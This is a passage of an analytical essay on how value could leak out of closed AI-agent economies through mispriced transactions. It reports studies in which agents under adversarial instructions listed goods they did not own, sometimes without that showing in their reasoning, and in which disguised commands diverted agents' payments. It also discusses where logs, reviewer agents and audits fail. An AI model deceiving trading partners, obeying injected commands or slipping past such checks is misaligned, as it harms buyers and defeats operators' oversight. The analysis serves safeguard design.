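| **Over-invoiced import** | Agent pays 400 credits for outside data worth 100 | 300 out | Ordinary money, through the supplier |
| **Under-invoiced import** | Agent pays 100 credits for data worth 400, and the user pays the rest outside | 300 in | More data than the agent's budget allows |
| **Over-invoiced export** | Outside customer pays 400 credits for a report worth 100, using the user's money | 300 in | More credits than other users have |
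| **Under-invoiced export** | Agent sells a report worth 400 credits to the user's own company for 100 | 300 out | A cheap report to use or resell outside |

The two inward types matter because Tomašev and colleagues suggest giving all users equal amounts of agent currency, so that their agents can bid for shared resources on equal terms. A rich user who brought in extra value through false prices would defeat that purpose.

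Mispricing is harder at the currency exchange because the rate is public. But if the operator lets users withdraw their earnings and not their original budget, a user could still misstate where the credits came from.

### The argument

The case that an agent economy could leak in this way has five premises:

1. The economy needs permitted crossings.
2. Checks at a crossing can confirm the form of a transaction more easily than the worth of what changes hands.
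3. The worth of some services is hard for the operator to know.
4. Someone gains from the transfer.
5. The parties can settle the difference between the declared price and the true one.

If all five hold, value can leave through transactions that break no rule the gateway can check, though such transfers may not be common.

The first premise is true of any agent economy meant to do useful work for outsiders, but not of every sandbox. Tomašev and colleagues suggest testing agents for high-risk sectors in a sealed sandbox, where no one outside would lose anything from a false price. The operator can also keep the crossings few and narrow.

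### What a complete log shows

An objection to the second premise is that the operator of an agent economy, like the operator of an online game, can record every order, message and payment.

A real payment system, x402, shows the limits of such a log. It lets agents pay for online services one request at a time in a digital currency tied to the dollar, and the payments appear on a public ledger. In *How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?*, Ling, Zhou and colleagues (2026) examined 136.7 million payments, worth $44.1 million, made on one blockchain between September 2025 and June 2026. They classed 21 percent of the payments as fictitious because a wallet had paid itself or the money had circulated within a closed group of wallets. Another 64 percent stayed within groups of wallets linked by signs such as a shared source of funds.

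Even with every payment on record, Ling and colleagues could only narrow the value of genuine independent trade to between $188,000 and $20.3 million. The ledger shows that each payer authorised the payment, but not who controls the wallets or whether anyone wanted the service. The operator of a closed economy could learn more by requiring users to register, but would then depend on what they declared.

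*BazaarBench* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) found a similar weakness in a simulated second-hand market. Each of three markets had 100 agents, which traded goods taken from real eBay listings for 30 simulated days. The model under test then controlled 20 agents for another seven days. Under ordinary instructions, the agents were to list only goods they owned and describe them truthfully. Under adversarial instructions, they were to get money from other agents, for example by listing goods they did not own or overstating the condition of goods.

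Across five models, the share of the tested sellers' agreed sales completed with a missing or overstated item rose from 15.4 to 33.4 percent. The platform recorded a sale as completed based only on both agents' confirmation, and the completion rate for the tested agents' agreed transactions fell only slightly, from 86 percent under ordinary instructions to 83 percent.

An agent's operator may be able to read the agent's written reasoning, which is evidence that customs lacks. When three of the models tried to list missing or overstated goods under adversarial instructions, their reasoning had usually considered doing so first. But GPT-5.4-mini tried to list 22 items it did not own, and its reasoning considered only 5 such listings. Reasoning that considers a false listing can therefore support a finding of intent, but the absence of such reasoning does not show that a transaction was honest.

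### How well an operator can know the price

Many things agents buy are easy to price. An agent may pay a data service a fixed $0.001 per query, and the operator can see what other customers paid for the same query. The third premise is weak for services like these, though a small false margin can still add up over many purchases.

The case that AI agents could move value this way is much stronger for one-off goods and services. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes a December 2025 experiment in which 69 of the company's employees let agents buy and sell their belongings for a week. The agents posted listings and haggled in ordinary language without consulting the employees. In the version whose deals the employees carried out, the agents agreed on 186 sales worth just over $4,000.

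Anthropic also ran three other versions of the market for comparison. In two of them, it randomly assigned each person's agent either Claude Opus 4.5 or the weaker Claude Haiku 4.5. The same broken folding bike sold between the same two people for $65 when Opus was selling and $38 when Haiku was. A lab-grown ruby sold for $65 with Opus and $35 with Haiku, though nobody was trying to hide a transfer in any of these sales.

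If the operator of such a market treated the midpoint of the two bike prices, $51.50, as normal and allowed 25 percent either way, it would accept prices from $38.63 to $64.38 and flag both honest sales. A range wide enough to include both sales would also include many deliberately false prices.

Research reports, custom software and specialised data are probably at least as hard to price as a used bike. An operator could check that a 400-credit market analysis exists and covers the right subject, but would need an expert to judge whether it was worth 400 credits or 100.

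### Who would gain

The motive to misprice could come from an AI agent's user, even if the agent itself has no obvious use for money outside the economy. For example, an employee who directs a company's purchasing agent could profit by having it overpay a friend, because the credits belong to the company.

Users spending their own credits have a motive to misprice only if the operator restricts withdrawals. Suppose the operator buys credits back at $0.60 each to discourage people from cashing out, but suppliers receive $1 per credit. A user with 300 spare credits would get $180 by selling them back and $300, or $120 more, by overpaying a supplier the user owns.

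The operator could put a levy on outside purchases, which would work like an import duty. A user pays 1.67 credits for a dollar at the exchange, or one credit plus the levy through the overpriced purchase. The purchase stops being profitable only when the levy exceeds 67 percent, as in Bhagwati's comparison of duties with the parallel premium. If users could freely exchange credits at $1 each, they would gain nothing by overpricing. The fourth premise therefore depends partly on the operator's own rules, and stricter insulation strengthens the motive to get round it.

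Whether an agent would go along with its user is a separate matter. Wang and colleagues' results vary greatly between models:

| | Missing or overstated goods, ordinary instructions | Missing or overstated goods, adversarial instructions |
|---|---|---|
| **GPT-5.5** | 13.1% | 16.2% |
| **GPT-5.4** | 13.9% | 55.5% |
| **GPT-5.4-mini** | 15.2% | 16.3% |
| **GPT-OSS-120B** | 17.5% | 31.1% |
| **DeepSeek-V4-Pro** | 19.7% | 41.4% |

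The percentages are shares of the sales each model agreed to as a seller. A small increase does not necessarily mean that a model refused to cheat, because GPT-5.4-mini tried to list goods it did not own equally often under both sets of instructions. The experiment also tested whether agents would cheat a buyer. An agent might be more willing to overpay a supplier its user had chosen, because no other trader would seem to lose.

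Agents might also find a profitable dishonest strategy without being told to. *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth* (2026) cites studies in which language-model agents deceived their trading partners under pressure and even simple pricing programs learned to collude because it was profitable. Neither result concerns false prices at a gateway, so the idea that agents would learn to misprice trades there remains a conjecture.

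### Settling the difference

As with importers and their suppliers, the parties have to trust each other unless one person controls both sides. The user who owns the data supplier already has the extra $300. Common control may be easier to arrange among agents than among importing firms, because software takes little effort to copy. *Agent Bazaar* (2026) studies fraud in which a single agent poses as several sellers and posts differently worded versions of the same dishonest offer.

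In the x402 data, money often returned to where it started. In one group of 337 wallets, each began with either $40 or $50 from the same source. Together they made 31.6 million payments to one recipient. That recipient took in about $416,000 in total and sent 98 percent of it back to the source. Ling and colleagues do not claim that one person controlled the group. A company that manages many customers' agents might also fund them from one account, but that alone would not explain why the recipient sent the money back.

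### Losing value by mistake

Most losses in agent trading experiments involve poor judgement. In the first phase of Anthropic's *Project Vend*, an agent running on Claude Sonnet 3.7 managed a small shop in the company's San Francisco office for about a month in 2025. It priced metal cubes without doing any research and sold some below cost. Customers talked it into many discounts, and it gave away items including a bag of crisps and a tungsten cube. It also did not accept an offer of $100 for a six-pack of soft drinks that cost $15 online.

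The shop lost value to its customers because the agent was too eager to please, not because it wanted to enrich them. Some customers deliberately tried to get it to misbehave. In a follow-up report, Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), newer models and better tools largely eliminated the loss-making weeks, but staff still tried to exploit the agent, for example by offering to buy gold bars below the market price.

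Microsoft researchers Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025) studied such mistakes on a larger scale in *Magentic Marketplace*. They simulated markets with up to 100 customers and 300 businesses, each with its own agent. The customers' agents looked for restaurants or building contractors that met every requirement at the lowest price. With ideal search results, the best models came close to the greatest possible benefit for customers. But when the researchers tested the effect of timing, agents accepted the first offer they received 60 to 100 percent of the time and almost never chose the third. The researchers estimate that responding first gave a business a 10- to 30-fold advantage, although the smallest advantage they report is 4.5-fold.

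They also let some businesses put false credentials, scare stories about competitors or disguised commands in their descriptions. The disguised commands often led the more vulnerable models to send all their payments to the dishonest business, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 was almost unaffected. In these tests, the seller deliberately took value by deceiving the buyer's agent rather than colluding with it. *SoK* (2026), a survey of security in agent commerce, also warns that persuasive messages can lead an agent to accept bad terms.

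A bad price can also favour the buyer. *Agent Bazaar* found that competing agents undercut one another until they were selling below cost. An outside customer who buys at such a price takes value out of the agent economy, as with an under-invoiced export, although nobody has made a false statement.

An agent's pricing mistakes can be large enough to hide a deliberate transfer. In *Project Deal*, Opus earned $2.68 more than Haiku when selling the same item and paid $2.45 less when buying it, differences of 12 to 13 percent of the average price. The people with the weaker agent did not seem to notice. On a scale where 4 meant fair to both sides, participants gave Opus's deals an average of 4.05 and Haiku's 4.06. A single overpriced purchase is therefore poor evidence of intent, and repeated overpayments to one supplier, with normal prices elsewhere, would be better evidence.

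None of these studies documents people using agreed false prices to take value out of a closed agent economy. *BazaarBench* comes closest to deliberate misstatement, but the researchers ordered the misstatement, the money was simulated, and the buyers were victims rather than partners. The x402 payments involved real money and probably some deliberate deception about the amount of trade. But x402 is not a closed economy, and money that circulates within a group of wallets has not left that group.

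A direct test would need a restricted currency, outside suppliers and users who profit from getting value out. *Empowering Economic Simulation for Massively Multiplayer Online Games through Generative Agent-Based Modeling* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) presents a simulated game economy that researchers might adapt. Its agents, modelled on real players' records, work, trade and bargain through private messages. The paper reports how agents specialise and how prices move, but not whether value leaves the economy.

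### Safeguards and their costs

The most direct safeguard is for a person to approve each crossing. In *Distributional AGI Safety*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) propose that agents reach outside data only through vetted gateways, and that people verify financial transactions before they affect the real world. A reviewer who knew the market for data could stop the 400-credit purchase. But agents can make thousands of decisions in the time a person takes to read one invoice, so reviewing everything would remove much of the benefit of using them. Reviewing only large purchases would take less time, but might shift false prices to other routes, as partial inspection did in the Philippines.

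A second agent could do the reviewing faster. In the later phase of *Project Vend*, Anthropic gave the shopkeeper an AI "CEO" that had to approve its financial decisions. Discounts fell by about 80 percent, but the CEO approved requests for lenient treatment of customers about eight times as often as it refused them. Refunds tripled, and store credits doubled. Anthropic points out that both agents ran on the same model and shared many of its weaknesses. Requiring the shopkeeper to research prices and delivery times before making an offer worked better, but it also led to higher prices and longer waits.

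Inspecting what a seller delivers works well against missing or misdescribed goods. Wang and colleagues recalculated their results as if every buyer who inspected an item had caught any problem and refused to buy. Adversarial instructions had raised average earnings from $20 to $33 per agent per week, but after this correction the increase was from $17.65 to $18.18. The correction assumes perfect inspection and a buyer who wants to avoid being cheated. A buyer who is part of the scheme has no reason to refuse, and the overpriced data would pass inspection because it is what the supplier promised.

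Ratings have the same weakness, since a buyer who has agreed to overpay will not complain.

The operator would catch the under-invoiced import in the table by comparing records from both sides, since the supplier received $400 but the agent declared 100 credits. Both records show 400 for the over-invoiced purchase, so the operator would have to see what the supplier charged other customers. Some honest suppliers would refuse to share their prices, and agents would lose access to their services.

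A range of accepted prices would suit standard services but not one-off work, as the folding bike shows. Using the range only to choose purchases for review would avoid automatically blocking honest trades, a common complaint in RuneScape, but someone would have to review those purchases.

Requiring users to disclose what they own would address the easiest way to settle a false price. Tomašev and colleagues discuss registering agents and giving them verifiable credentials, which are digital proofs of facts such as identity. The operator could then look more closely at purchases from a supplier that the agent's own user controls. Such a purchase may be honest, so the operator would still need an arm's-length price for comparison. Disclosure also reduces users' privacy somewhat, and users may lie about what they own.

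Payment records can reveal some undisclosed links, but they can mislead. A popular online service and its customers form the same star-shaped network that helped researchers find gold sellers in Lineage. Ling and colleagues note that regular timing and identical payments, which would look suspicious among human traders, are normal for honest agents. Their main test is whether money reaches someone outside the payer's group. It can identify circular payments, but not an overpriced purchase from a supplier whose link to the buyer is unknown.

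An audit after the purchase could also examine the agent's reasoning and check whether anyone used the data. As with customs audits, the culprit may have disappeared by then, so the operator could require a deposit. If audits catch one in ten false purchases and a user gains $120 from each, the penalty has to exceed $1,200 to make cheating unprofitable on average. An honest user would then have to set aside more than $1,200 to buy $400 of data. Catching half the false purchases would reduce the deposit to just over $240, but the operator would have to audit about five times as many transactions.
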